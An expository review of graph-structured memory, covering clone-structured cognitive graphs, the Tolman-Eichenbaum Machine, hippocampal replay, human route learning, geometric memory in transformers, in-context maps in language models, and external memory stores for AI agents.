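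The "chunks" in LLaMA-3 also differ from those in the chunking model in that they are patterns of activity at one token rather than runs of items over time. Wu and colleagues left the unsupervised discovery of chunks spanning several tokens to future work. The evidence for composition over time therefore comes from the small recurrent networks, whose activity contained more and longer chunks when they learned words with more levels of nesting.

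### Where two experiences meet

Suppose someone walks from the station through the square to the museum, and on another day from the park through the square to the harbour. If they recognize the square as the same place, they can work out how to get from the station to the harbour. These are the sequences A-C-E and B-C-D again, but here A-C-D is a useful inference instead of an error.

A memory that stores each walk as a chunk does not produce this route. It can record which chunk follows another, but the new route leaves one chunk and joins the other partway through. Smaller chunks do not solve the problem either, because the model places chunks end to end, and combining "station, square" with "square, harbour" would include the square twice.

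A simple chain finds the route because it has only one entry for the square. But if the two walks went through different squares that looked alike, the chain would also join the walks and predict a route that does not exist. To build a map from sequences, a memory has to determine whether two identical observations come from the same place. George and colleagues' model does this by learning several hidden states, or clones, for each observation.

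## Graph-structured memory learned from sequences

A graph-structured memory represents places or other states as nodes and the possible steps between them as edges, so it can be used to find routes that nobody has travelled. Experience comes as a sequence, and George and colleagues learn a graph from it using a model they call a clone-structured cognitive graph. They propose the model as an account of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation.

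### How clones keep two sequences apart

An observation can have several hidden states, called clones, which all produce that observation but can lead to different next states. For the sequences A-C-E and B-C-D, C needs two clones. A leads to C₁, which leads to E, and B leads to C₂, which leads to D. The method of adding up separate contributions fails when A-F-D and B-F-E also occur, but two clones of F handle these sequences in the same way.

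The probability of a sequence adds up all the ways in which clones could have produced it:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ P(*z*₁) P(*z*₂|*z*₁) … P(*z*ₙ|*z*ₙ₋₁).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the observations and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the hidden states. The sum runs over every way of choosing one clone for each observation. Suppose half the sequences start with A and half with B. If C has only one clone, A-C-E has a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so does A-C-D, which never occurred. With two clones of C, the probability of A-C-E rises to 1/2 and that of A-C-D falls to zero.

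The training data have no labels for which clone to use. The model starts with random transition probabilities and improves them by expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each clone was at each moment, given the whole sequence. The second treats these estimates as fractional counts and recalculates the transition probabilities from them.

Suppose A initially leads to C₁ with probability 0.6 and to C₂ with probability 0.4, B does the reverse, and both clones lead to D and E equally often. In the first round, C₁ gets 0.6 of the credit for A-C-E and 0.4 of the credit for B-C-D, so it now leads to E with probability 0.6. In the second round, the path through C₁ has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the path through C₂ has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the share of C₁ in A-C-E is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. In the next three rounds it rises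 to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. By then the clones have separated, with C₁ used almost entirely in A-C-E and C₂ almost entirely in B-C-D. If all the probabilities were exactly equal at the start, the clones would never separate, which is why the starting values are random.

The idea of cloning states comes from a 1987 data compression method, which added clones greedily and could produce far too many. George and colleagues fix the number of clones in advance, at 20 per observation in most of their experiments, and the model learns how to use them during training. Limiting each observation to its own clones also reduces computation. With four observations and 20 clones each, an ordinary hidden Markov model would have 80 × 80 = 6,400 possible transitions to compute at every step, while the cloned model has 20 × 20 = 400.

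### From random walks to maps

To learn about space, the model also needs to know how the agent moved. Each factor P(*z*₂|*z*₁) becomes P(*z*₂, *a*₁|*z*₁), the probability of taking action *a*₁ in state *z*₁ and arriving in state *z*₂. The actions are just numbers, so the data don't specify that action 0 means "north" or that north is the opposite of south.

George and colleagues trained the model on a random walk of 50,000 steps through the room with 48 places and only four colours. The most likely path through the hidden states used exactly 48 of them, and the transitions between these states reproduced the layout of the room. The model had no built-in representation of distance or two-dimensional space. When it received observations without actions, it only partly recovered the layout.

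A large empty room is harder to learn, because only the places near the walls look distinctive. The model still learned a room of 6 by 8 places. In a room of 9 by 11, it learned the edges well but could not tell apart a few places in the middle, where a walker can take many steps before seeing anything that reveals its position.

Once the model has a graph, it can plan by passing messages along the edges. Given the current clone and a goal, which can be an observation or a particular clone, it sends messages outward from the current clone, one step at a time, until they reach the goal. A backward pass then recovers the actions that lead there. If an obstacle blocks the planned route, the agent plans again from its current position.

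The graph can also reveal larger parts. In a maze of 16 connected rooms, neither the rooms nor the places within them had unique observations. George and colleagues applied a standard method for finding densely connected groups of nodes to the learned graph. The method split some rooms into two or three groups, but no group extended across two rooms. Applying it again revealed four larger areas. An agent could then plan a route between areas, then between rooms, then between places. Routes planned using groups that ignored the room boundaries were 35 percent longer on average.

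### Joining separate walks

The harder problem is to connect experiences that never occurred together. George and colleagues made two rooms, each 8 by 6 places, that shared a 3 by 3 patch in their corners. The first room also contained an identical-looking patch elsewhere. The model received a separate walk of 10,000 steps through each room, and neither walk included a step between the parts unique to each room.

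The model joined the two rooms at the shared patch and kept the lookalike patch separate, so it could plan routes between any two places in the combined map. When an agent was placed in the shared patch, clones for both patches were active, and the agent was uncertain which patch it was in until it took one step outside.

The model could have learned the two walks without joining the rooms. It had enough clones to represent each room in full, and two separate maps would have predicted the walks at least as well. It probably learned a single map because George and colleagues add a small constant to every transition count. In a related experiment, they credit this constant with removing redundant clones. It penalizes duplicates because splitting the same experience between two states leaves fewer real counts for each. The joined map is simpler, but it would be wrong if the two corner patches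 were really different places that looked alike.

The earlier walks through the town square show when the model does the opposite. Suppose a walker who comes from the station always turns left at the square and reaches the museum, while a walker who comes from the park always turns right and reaches the harbour. Each turn has a probability of 1/2 if the square has one clone, and 1 if it has two. Splitting the square therefore raises the likelihood, and the resulting graph contains no route from the station to the harbour, even though both walks pass through the same square. If walkers from either side turned left and right equally often, splitting the square would not raise the likelihood.

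Some neurons in the rat hippocampus behave similarly. When a rat repeatedly runs a figure-eight maze, these neurons, called splitter cells, each fire in the shared central corridor before only one of the two turns, left or right. George and colleagues' model also learned separate clones for that corridor. In another test, the model learned five rooms that contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements. The training data did not mark when the agent changed rooms, but with enough training the model formed different clones for each room.

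### Space as a latent sequence

The hippocampus also contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Space is a latent sequence* that these neurons represent the sequence of observations and actions that led to the current moment, not coordinates. An experimenter who knows where the animal is can plot a neuron's activity on a map, which can make it look as if the neuron represents coordinates, but the animal has no such map and does not need one to navigate.

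In one of their simulations, the agent received only the view in the direction it was facing and could only turn or move relative to its own body. The clone model learned four states for each place, one for each direction the agent could face. Another simulation extended the experiment with overlapping rooms to four rooms in a ring. The model learned from each room separately but joined them correctly into a ring, and could find the shorter way around it. When the agent explored four mazes that did not overlap, the model kept their maps separate.

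Raju and colleagues report that the model explains more than a dozen findings about the hippocampus, including how place cells respond when a room changes shape or a landmark moves. The experiments had already been done, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, though its breadth is impressive. The model's input is a sequence, and so is the context that a clone represents, but the model stores a graph.

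### Learning the graph from images

George and colleagues' model receives clean symbols, but a place rarely looks exactly the same twice. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) replaces expectation maximization with gradient descent so that the graph can train together with an image network. This network converts each picture into one of a few tokens from a learned codebook, and the clones belong to these tokens.

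They tested the system in four environments where each place had a digit from 0 to 9, and every visit showed a new handwritten example of that digit. Many places shared a digit. The system was trained on 4 to 10 random walks of 10,000 steps each.

To score the maps, Nikzad and colleagues compared the learned links between places with the real ones. Recall is the share of real links that the model found, and precision is the share of its links that are real. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect map. Recall was 1.00 everywhere, but F1 depended heavily on which learned links counted:

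| Environment | Places | F1, links used on a test walk | F1, all links with probability above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room with four digits | 16 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Maze with narrow corridors | 19 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Room with a uniform interior | 36 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The higher F1 scores are less informative than they look, because they mainly confirm that the clones correspond to places. To get these scores, Nikzad and colleagues took a new walk, found the most likely sequence of clones, and kept the links that this sequence used often. A real walk follows only real links, so if the clones identify places correctly, the kept links will be correct almost automatically, however many false links the graph also contains. A better test of the graph is to check the model's most likely result for each action in each place. This was right in 97 to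 100 percent of cases, so the model's strongest links are accurate even though it also has many weak false ones.

Training the two networks together can collapse the codebook, so that the system learns a single token instead of a map. This happens because a sequence is easiest to predict when every image gets the same token, and the prediction loss grows with the length of the walk, so it can outweigh the image network's own loss. Nikzad and colleagues prevented this by dividing the prediction loss by the length of the walk, gradually increasing its weight, and penalizing uneven use of the tokens.

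Nikzad and colleagues still made some choices by hand. In the room with a uniform interior, they gave the repeated digit 20 clones and the others 4. The image network could also use digit labels during its initial training, although they state that it can learn without labels. They have not tested the system in three-dimensional or changing environments.

Unlike George and colleagues' likelihood, theirs takes the walker's actions as given and scores only the observations. Turning left at the square leads to the museum with probability 1, wherever the walker came from, so using a single clone for the square does not lower the likelihood. The graph can then include the route from the station to the harbour, and habitual turns are no longer evidence for two squares.

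### Keeping structure apart from content

A clone graph learns an environment's layout and contents together, but George and colleagues showed that the layout can be reused with new contents. They trained the model on one room, then moved the agent to a room with the same layout but different observations. They froze the transitions between clones and relearned only which observation each clone produces. After 20 steps along the edge of the new room, the model could plan a shortcut back to the start through places it had never visited, although it could not predict what it would see on the way. The two rooms must have the same layout because the model reuses the old graph node for node.

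In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) separate layout and content from the beginning. They named their model after Edward Tolman, who proposed that animals form cognitive maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory for relations. The model uses three vectors: *g* encodes the position in an abstract structure, *x* encodes the current observation, and *p* is the tensor product of *g* and *x*, with the position as the role and the observation as the filler.

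When the agent moves, a set of weights for that action turns the old *g* into a new one. The model uses the new *g* to retrieve the matching *p* from memory and predict what the agent will see. When the real observation arrives, the model binds it to *g* and stores the result. To correct errors in *g* that accumulate over many steps, the model can also use the observation to retrieve positions where a similar one occurred.

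The weights that update *g* change slowly, over training in many environments, and are shared by all of them. The memory changes at every step and is specific to one environment. To be useful, the weights must give each place its own *g* and produce that same *g* whenever the agent returns, whichever route it took. In a family tree, for example, "uncle" must have the same effect on *g* as "father" followed by "brother", but a different effect from "brother" followed by "father".

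The model can therefore predict the result of a step it has never taken. Whittington and colleagues give an example of a layout with 42 links. An agent that knows the general structure can infer all of them after 18 steps, enough to visit every place once, while an agent without this knowledge has to travel every link. After training on many environments, the model's accuracy in a new one increased with the share of places it had visited rather than the share of links it had travelled. The model made similar inferences on ordered lists and family trees. After learning that A > B > C > D > E, it could answer that B is three places above E, even when the items were new.

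The model's activity also came to resemble activity in the brain. In simulated open spaces, some units of *g* became active at regularly spaced positions, like the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. These patterns carried over to new environments. Units of *p* resembled place cells, and the positions where they were active appeared to change at random between environments, as they do for real place cells.

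Whittington and colleagues predicted that these moves are not fully random. A place cell's activity depends partly on grid cells, so in a new environment it should tend to fire where the same grid cells are active. They tested this on existing recordings from seven rats and four mice. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how active the grid cell was at the place cell's preferred location in each of two environments. The correlation between environments was 0.32 over 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 over 64 pairs in the mice, both higher than expected by chance and close to the model's 0.31. Another measure was significant in the rats but not in the mice. The results support the idea that hippocampal codes reuse a common structure, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

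Recordings do not clearly favour one model over the other. When rodents got a reward after every fourth lap of a track, some of their hippocampal neurons fired mainly on one particular lap, and both models reproduce this. The clone graph has a separate clone of each position for each lap. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the difference between laps comes from *g*, so this model predicts that cells in the entorhinal cortex also distinguish the laps, but the original experiment did not record from there.

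George and colleagues point out that their clone graph can plan a route to any goal chosen after training and can calculate probabilities exactly, whereas the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine cannot plan in this way and has to approximate the probabilities. The clone graph can also learn an irregular layout from a single environment, but it cannot infer a link it has never experienced unless an earlier environment had the same one.

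### What each memory merges and which routes it allows

Chains, chunks and both kinds of map all receive their experience as a sequence. They store it differently, and this determines which new routes each can produce:

| Memory | What it merges | What it keeps apart | New routes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order chain | All occurrences of the same observation | Different observations | Any series of familiar steps, including impossible routes through lookalike places |
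| Chunks | Repetitions of the same run | The same item in different chunks | Familiar chunks in a new order |
| Clone graph | Occurrences that one hidden state can explain | Occurrences of the same observation that predict different futures | Any series of learned transitions between hidden states |
| Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine | Different series of moves that lead to the same position | Position and content, and the contents of different environments | Routes over untravelled links that the general structure implies |

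A chain and a clone graph can contain the same kind of link and differ only in their nodes. The chain has one node for each distinct view of a square, while the clone graph can have a separate node for each square, even if two squares look alike.

### Maps composed of other maps

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine combines a position with an observation, which helps an agent predict what it will see but not decide what to do. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) suggest that the hippocampus builds a map of a new room by combining several familiar maps, each centred on one thing, such as a reward, a wall or an object.

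The brain has cells suited to this. Object-vector cells fire when an animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. A population of them can encode "the reward is three steps north". If the animal takes one step north, the code changes to "two steps north", and the same rule applies in every room. The hippocampus would then bind this vector to the code for the animal's position. In one illustration, five grid cells and four object-vector cells combine to make 20 hippocampal cells, one for the product of each pair. When the animal returns to the same position, the grid code retrieves the vector, which indicates where to go.

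Bakermans and colleagues trained networks to choose the best action in simulated rooms. One network received only the agent's absolute position, and the other received vectors to the reward and the walls. Both learned to reach the reward in a single room. When the walls and the reward moved, only the network given vectors still chose good actions, and it needed no further training.

The comparison shows that vectors are useful, but it is an easy test. The first network had no information about where the walls and reward were in the new room, so it was bound to fail. The second received a complete set of vectors, which a real animal would have to work out for itself.

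### Building a map during replay

An animal that finds a reward needs to update its memory of places all over the room, and visiting them would be slow. Bakermans and colleagues propose that it does this through replay, in which the hippocampal neurons of a resting or sleeping animal fire in a sequence that traces a path. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, replay takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while running the same path takes seconds. Researchers first linked replay to the storage of past experience. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, notes that it might also help guide future behaviour, or might simply reflect how the neurons were already connected.

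In Bakermans and colleagues' model, replay moves an imaginary agent through the room, updates its position and its vector to the reward at each step, and stores the two together. One imagined visit to each place, in any order, is enough to store the vector from there. The usual alternative in reinforcement learning, which passes an estimate of future reward from each place to its neighbours, needs many more visits if replay follows random paths. It can match the model's speed only if replay runs backwards along the best routes.

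Imagined steps can be inaccurate, and the errors build up. Repeated replays reduce the problem because independent errors tend to cancel out. In a simulated task where the agent had to run home after exploring, storing vectors during replay led to a much smaller final error than only keeping track of the way home. It also took fewer replays than learning the value of each action.

The model predicts that some neurons should first fire for a distant location during replay, and only later start firing when the animal is there. Bakermans and colleagues published this prediction in a preprint, then tested it on existing recordings of rodents that alternated between a fixed "home" well and a reward at an unpredictable location. For every neuron active in a replay, they used the other neurons to work out which location was being replayed when that neuron fired. They then compared the neuron's activity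 at that location before and after the replay.

After replays at the home well, activity increased on average at the replayed location, even when that location was more than 50 centimetres from the well. Replays elsewhere, including a sample matched for time in the experiment, did not have this effect. When the home well moved on the second day, a group of neurons tended to lose activity at a certain distance and direction from the old well and gain it at the same distance and direction from the new one. The same neurons tended to have replayed the locations where their activity changed. One would expect this if the hippocampus reuses a vector code, although the researchers could not follow individual neurons from one day to the next.

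Bakermans and colleagues used a second dataset to test whether the effect extends beyond rewards. When doors in a four-room maze were locked without warning, neurons that fired unexpectedly at a locked door were more likely to start firing in new places later. The dataset had too few neurons to reconstruct the replayed paths, so they call these results suggestive.

Both datasets show only correlations. Nobody blocked the replays to see whether the new activity still appeared, so replay could reflect a change that was already under way. The recordings also came only from the hippocampus, but testing the central claim, that replay binds grid cells to object-vector cells, would require recording all three groups of cells at once. *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* reports brain-imaging evidence that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex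 are involved when people work out how something is built from parts. This fits the proposal but does not test the mechanism.

### Graph knowledge in people

People who walk through an unfamiliar place could remember it as the routes they took, a graph of connected places, or an accurate map with consistent distances and directions. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, tried to tell these apart with a virtual hedge maze that people explored on foot while wearing a headset. The 32 participants in the analysis had ten minutes to find eight objects. They then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route while the objects were hidden. In 40 percent of the trials, a barrier blocked a shortest path.

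Participants reached the right object in 53 percent of trials without a barrier and 60 percent of trials with one, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing among the eight objects. In successful trials, 62.6 percent of direct routes and 90.1 percent of detours were new, meaning that the participant had not walked the same path in either direction while exploring. A memory of complete routes alone cannot explain these new routes.

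The share of new routes is limited evidence, because people who are lost also take new routes. In unsuccessful trials without a barrier, 73 percent of the routes were new, which was not significantly different from the share in successful trials. The detour trials provide better evidence, because new routes were significantly more common in successful trials than in unsuccessful ones, where 71.7 percent were new.

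Participants also tended to choose the shorter of two paths that passed through the same number of junctions. A graph that records only which places are connected would give them no reason to prefer either. Chrastil and Warren therefore propose that people learn a labelled graph, with rough distances attached to the links and rough angles to the junctions. The clone graphs described above do not need such labels, because each link is one step of the same length.

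The labels do not seem to form an accurate map. In an earlier experiment with the same maze, Chrastil and Warren asked people to walk straight from one object to another, ignoring the hedges. The average directional error was about 70 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, and only 12 percent of participants had errors as low as about 20 degrees. Someone with consistent coordinates for the whole maze should have done much better. After a short exploration, most people apparently know how places connect and roughly how far apart neighbouring ones are, but not where all the places lie in a single coordinate system.

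## How language models store relations in weights and in external memory

Facts can form a graph just as places can, with people, cities or words as the nodes. A language model can hold such a graph in its weights, which stay fixed after training, or in the activations it computes for the current text. Software can also keep the graph outside the model and add the relevant parts to the prompt.

### Two ways to memorize the same edges

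Suppose a network learns the path A–B–C–D one edge at a time. It has to predict B given A, A or C given B, and so on. It never sees A together with C or D. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways the weights could store these edges.

Associative memory is a lookup table. Let *f*(*u*)[*v*] be the network's score for *v* as the next token after *u*, and let Φ(*u*) be the vector for *u*. In the simplest case,

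*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)ᵀ W Φ(*v*), where W = Σ Φ(*u*) ⊗ Φ(*v*).

The sum runs over all the edges, and the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another because they are random. A chain memory uses the same kind of table, but here each edge counts in both directions. The scores for A are about 1 for B and about 0 for C and D, so the table doesn't show that C is closer to A than D is.

Geometric memory does without the table. The score is simply

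*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*),

so the vectors themselves have to be in suitable positions. One way to find such positions is to use the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. For the four-node path it is

[[1, −1, 0, 0], [−1, 2, −1, 0], [0, −1, 2, −1], [0, 0, −1, 1]].

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The Laplacian's first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and gives every node the same value, so it doesn't show the nodes' order along the path. The second eigenvector is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), with an eigenvalue of about 0.59. Multiplying the first row of the matrix by this vector gives 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38, which is about 0.59 × 0.65. Sorting the four nodes by their values in this eigenvector puts them in the right order, although the matrix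 lists only neighbours.

The nodes appear in order because this eigenvector keeps neighbours as close as possible. Among all vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero, it has the smallest total of squared differences across edges, about 0.59. Swapping the values of B and C would raise the total to 2. The two conditions prevent the nodes from all landing on one point, so A and D end up far apart.

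If each node's vector is its single value, A's score is 0.18 with B, −0.18 with C and −0.43 with D. The score falls with distance, even for pairs the network was not trained on. Each node also has higher scores with its neighbours than with its non-neighbours, so the four node values still encode the original edges.

### Finding one path among thousands

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether networks build and use such a geometry. They adapted a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 to make language models fail. The task uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a root. The network receives the last node of one arm, called the leaf, and has to output the path from the root to that leaf. The first step is the hard one because choosing the right arm requires tracing the leaf all the way back to the root. After that, each node has only one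 possible successor.

In the original task, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph with random labels. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a single fixed graph instead and trained networks to memorize its edges in both directions. They also trained the networks on the complete paths of 75 percent of the arms and tested them on the rest. The training data therefore included every edge of a test arm but not its complete path. The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 arms, with five, six or ten nodes on each path.

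A 12-layer transformer found the held-out paths with up to 100 percent accuracy. On graphs where its accuracy was lower, it still did far better than random guessing, which would pick the right arm once in 5,000 or 10,000 attempts.

In a stricter version, the networks learned path-finding only from pairs consisting of a leaf and the first node of its arm, with no feedback on the nodes in between. Accuracy on held-out leaves again reached 100 percent in the best case. Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, also succeeded in both versions.

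When the edges were in the prompt, by contrast, the transformer did no better than chance on graphs with only 2, 10 or 20 arms. During training, a network sees the correct path up to the node it has to predict, so it soon learns to copy the next node from the list of edges. Predicting the later nodes then provides no further training signal, and the network has to learn the first step in isolation. It ends up choosing an arm at random and following it correctly to the end, even when that leads to the wrong leaf.

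### Why a lookup table should have failed

With a lookup table, the network would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on. A path of ten nodes takes eight lookups in a row. If the network had ten possible operations at each step, it would have to find the right chain among 100 million. A chain with seven of the eight steps correct gives an answer as wrong as any other incorrect chain, so gradient descent has little to guide it.

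If all the nodes in an arm have similar vectors, the network can solve the task in one step by finding the neighbour of the root whose vector is closest to the leaf's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that, in both architectures, the vectors for a leaf and the first node of its arm were closer to each other than to those of other arms, even in arms whose paths the network had never seen.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also froze a transformer's node vectors at random values, which kept them from forming a geometry. The network then failed to learn path-finding even after 50,000 passes through the data. This supports the explanation, but they call it preliminary. Known proofs that composition is hard to learn mostly concern the worst case in a class of problems and do not cover this task.

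On the large graphs, a transformer that learned the edges only from root to leaf struggled to produce paths in either direction. On a harder graph, whose arms branch in two at every node, accuracy was still above chance, but the task was much harder when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

### Four explanations that fall short

Either kind of memory can fit the edges, so something else must favour the geometric kind. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four explanations and reject a simple version of each.

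The geometry also appeared in networks that learned only edges, so training on whole paths is not needed to create it. Those networks could then learn the first-step task with high accuracy on unseen paths, but the accuracy usually collapsed soon after its peak. In Mamba, training on edges alone gave an especially clear geometry.

The networks also have enough capacity for a lookup table. Small networks with frozen node vectors memorized the edges of several small graphs using one trainable layer. The same networks developed a geometry when nothing was frozen.

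A wide network learned the lookup table for a small path-star graph in two training steps but took about 100 to form the geometry. This is evidence against a third possibility, that gradient descent finds the geometry more easily.

The last explanation is economy, the main candidate so far for why training produces reusable parts. Economy does not clearly favour geometry here. A table grows with the number of edges and a geometry with the number of nodes, but these numbers are almost equal in a path-star graph and exactly equal in a 15-node cycle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that the two kinds of memory differ by at most about a factor of two, whether measured in bits or by the size of the weights. Economy could still favour geometry in a dense graph, which has many more edges than nodes.

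None of these pressures is necessary, but training settings affect the result. A small network that started with large random vectors and a low learning rate learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate, penalizing large weights or randomly switching off units during training made its memory more geometric. The paper's title is therefore right to claim only a tendency ("tend to").

### The spectral account

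To study the geometry by itself, Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept only the network's node vectors. This leaves a simple form of Node2Vec, a method that assigns a vector to each node of a graph. An earlier method, *DeepWalk* (2014), treats random walks through a graph as sentences and trains each node's vector to predict the nodes around it in the walk. The simplified Node2Vec learns only from single edges, so distant nodes never occur together in its data.

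Let V be the matrix with one row for each node's vector. A training step changes it by

ΔV = *η*CV,

where *η* is the learning rate and C measures the gap between the real neighbours and the predicted ones. If the initial vectors are large and nearly at right angles, C starts out close to a normalized Laplacian with its sign reversed. Each step then shrinks V along every eigenvector, and it shrinks V most where the eigenvalue is largest.

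The four-node path shows roughly how fast patterns shrink if we use the plain Laplacian and keep C constant. The eigenvector that orders the nodes has an eigenvalue of 0.59. Another eigenvector, (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), alternates in sign and has an eigenvalue of 3.41. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps leave about 55 percent of the ordering pattern but only 1.5 percent of the alternating one. In real training, C also changes. It approaches zero along the smoothest patterns, so these stop shrinking and survive.

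Smooth patterns contain information about the whole graph because they change little from one neighbour to the next. This is how local training data can produce a global map. Earlier theories explained the preference for such patterns by assuming too few dimensions, a penalty on the weights or training on distant pairs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same preference without any of these, in networks with 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. Their explanation relies partly on their observation that the eigenvectors stay nearly the same throughout training, which they could not prove.

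Some deeper networks also keep zigzag patterns, which place neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. These correct an error in the smooth patterns, which in the four-node example give A a higher score with itself (0.43) than with B, although A never follows A. Giving the zigzag a negative weight lowers each node's score with itself and raises its scores with its neighbours. The zigzags usually disappeared when the training data included pairs in which a node follows itself.

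Transformers had a similar geometry to Node2Vec, but a less orderly one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that a transformer mixes geometric storage with some associative storage, which would mean that its geometry could improve. The comparison cannot explain why geometric storage prevails over associative storage in a deep network, because Node2Vec has no separate matrix W and so cannot use an ordinary lookup table. Researchers do not yet know how the two kinds of memory compete during training, or exactly what solution even the simple network reaches.

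### What geometric memory cannot yet explain

All of this evidence comes from symbolic graphs and from small or medium-sized networks trained from scratch. Natural language describes relations in many ways, and names often span several tokens. Language models have mixed results on questions such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" when they have to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin looks more like two lookups in a row than a single geometric step.

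Geometric recall is also approximate. Unlike a lookup table, which can store an edge exactly, a geometry that places related nodes close together may imply an edge that does not exist. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that this could lead a model to invent associations. Geometric storage could also make a single fact harder to edit or delete, because moving one node's vector changes its score with every other node. If the facts are unrelated, there is no larger structure to discover, and the associative account is sufficient.

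### Maps that form within a prompt

A language model can acquire a geometry from its context as well as from training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of words, and averaged the activation vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens. The model's weights and stored word vectors did not change.

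As the walk got longer, the averages in the later layers came to form the grid. When the words were arranged on a ring instead, the averages formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the sixth layer, as their meanings would suggest, but by about the twenty-sixth they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the change using Dirichlet energy, the total squared distance between the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The second eigenvector minimized this same quantity for the four-node path. They proved that if a set of vectors minimizes this energy without collapsing, its two main directions of variation match the Laplacian's second and third eigenvectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words.

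Strong existing associations remained in place. When the words were the days of the week in scrambled order, the two main directions of variation still showed the normal weekly cycle, and a ring for the new order appeared in the third and fourth directions. The model still learned to follow the new order once it had enough context.

A simpler mechanism might account for part of the geometry. If each word's activation vector also contains a trace of the previous word, the average for a node will be a mixture of that node and its neighbours. On the path A–B–C–D, the averages for A and C would both contain some of B, so they would overlap more than those for A and D. The averages could then resemble a map even if the model never used one. Park and colleagues showed that the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, so it was not simply copying a neighbour after seeing it once or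 twice. They also found that changing the activation vectors along the main directions affected the predictions, though they describe this analysis as preliminary.

### Having a map without using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use these maps for anything else. They first reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in the reply. The map was at least as good in the second case, and only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

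In a second task, the models saw the walk, then examples of a simple rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40 percent right on 4-by-4 grids and generally did badly elsewhere. For single-step rules on a grid, even picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right about a third of the time.

Some models scored above 75 percent on the smaller grid when Lepori and colleagues gave them each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The map was also weaker in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues therefore call these maps largely "inert", meaning that an observer can find them but the model does not use them in the later task.

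Models that write out their reasoning did better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when they received the coordinates. They also often recognized that a walk came from a grid, which is easier than working out where each word belongs. The study did not include any models from 2026, which may do better.

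This gap resembles the one between the two versions of the path-star task. In both cases, networks had trouble reasoning over a graph that appeared only in the prompt. But the comparison is loose, because the path-star networks trained on one graph for thousands of passes, while the language models had to learn a new graph from a single prompt.

### Logs and graphs outside the model

A model that works as an agent over many steps or conversations may accumulate more information than fits in a prompt, so developers often give agents an external memory. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the software retrieves relevant records, adds them to the prompt and then updates the memory, without changing the model's weights.

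The simplest store is a chronological log. A more structured one is a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people and cities, and whose edges are named relations between them. Suppose Ann mentions in January that she lives in Leeds, and in June that she has moved to York. The two kinds of store handle this differently:

| Operation | Chronological log | Graph of entities and relations |
|---|---|---|
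| Writing | Add each message, or a short fact taken from it, with its date | Use a language model to extract "Ann", "lives in" and "Leeds", then add two nodes and an edge |
| Searching | Look for entries with similar words or vectors, or put the whole log in the prompt | Find the node for Ann and follow its edges |
| Updating | Add the June entry and leave the January one in place | Mark the edge to Leeds as out of date and add one to York |

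Real systems often combine these methods. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zep, a graph-based system, searches by vector similarity, by keywords and by following edges, then merges the results. Other systems, such as Mem0, store separate facts without edges and let a language model decide when to change or delete them.

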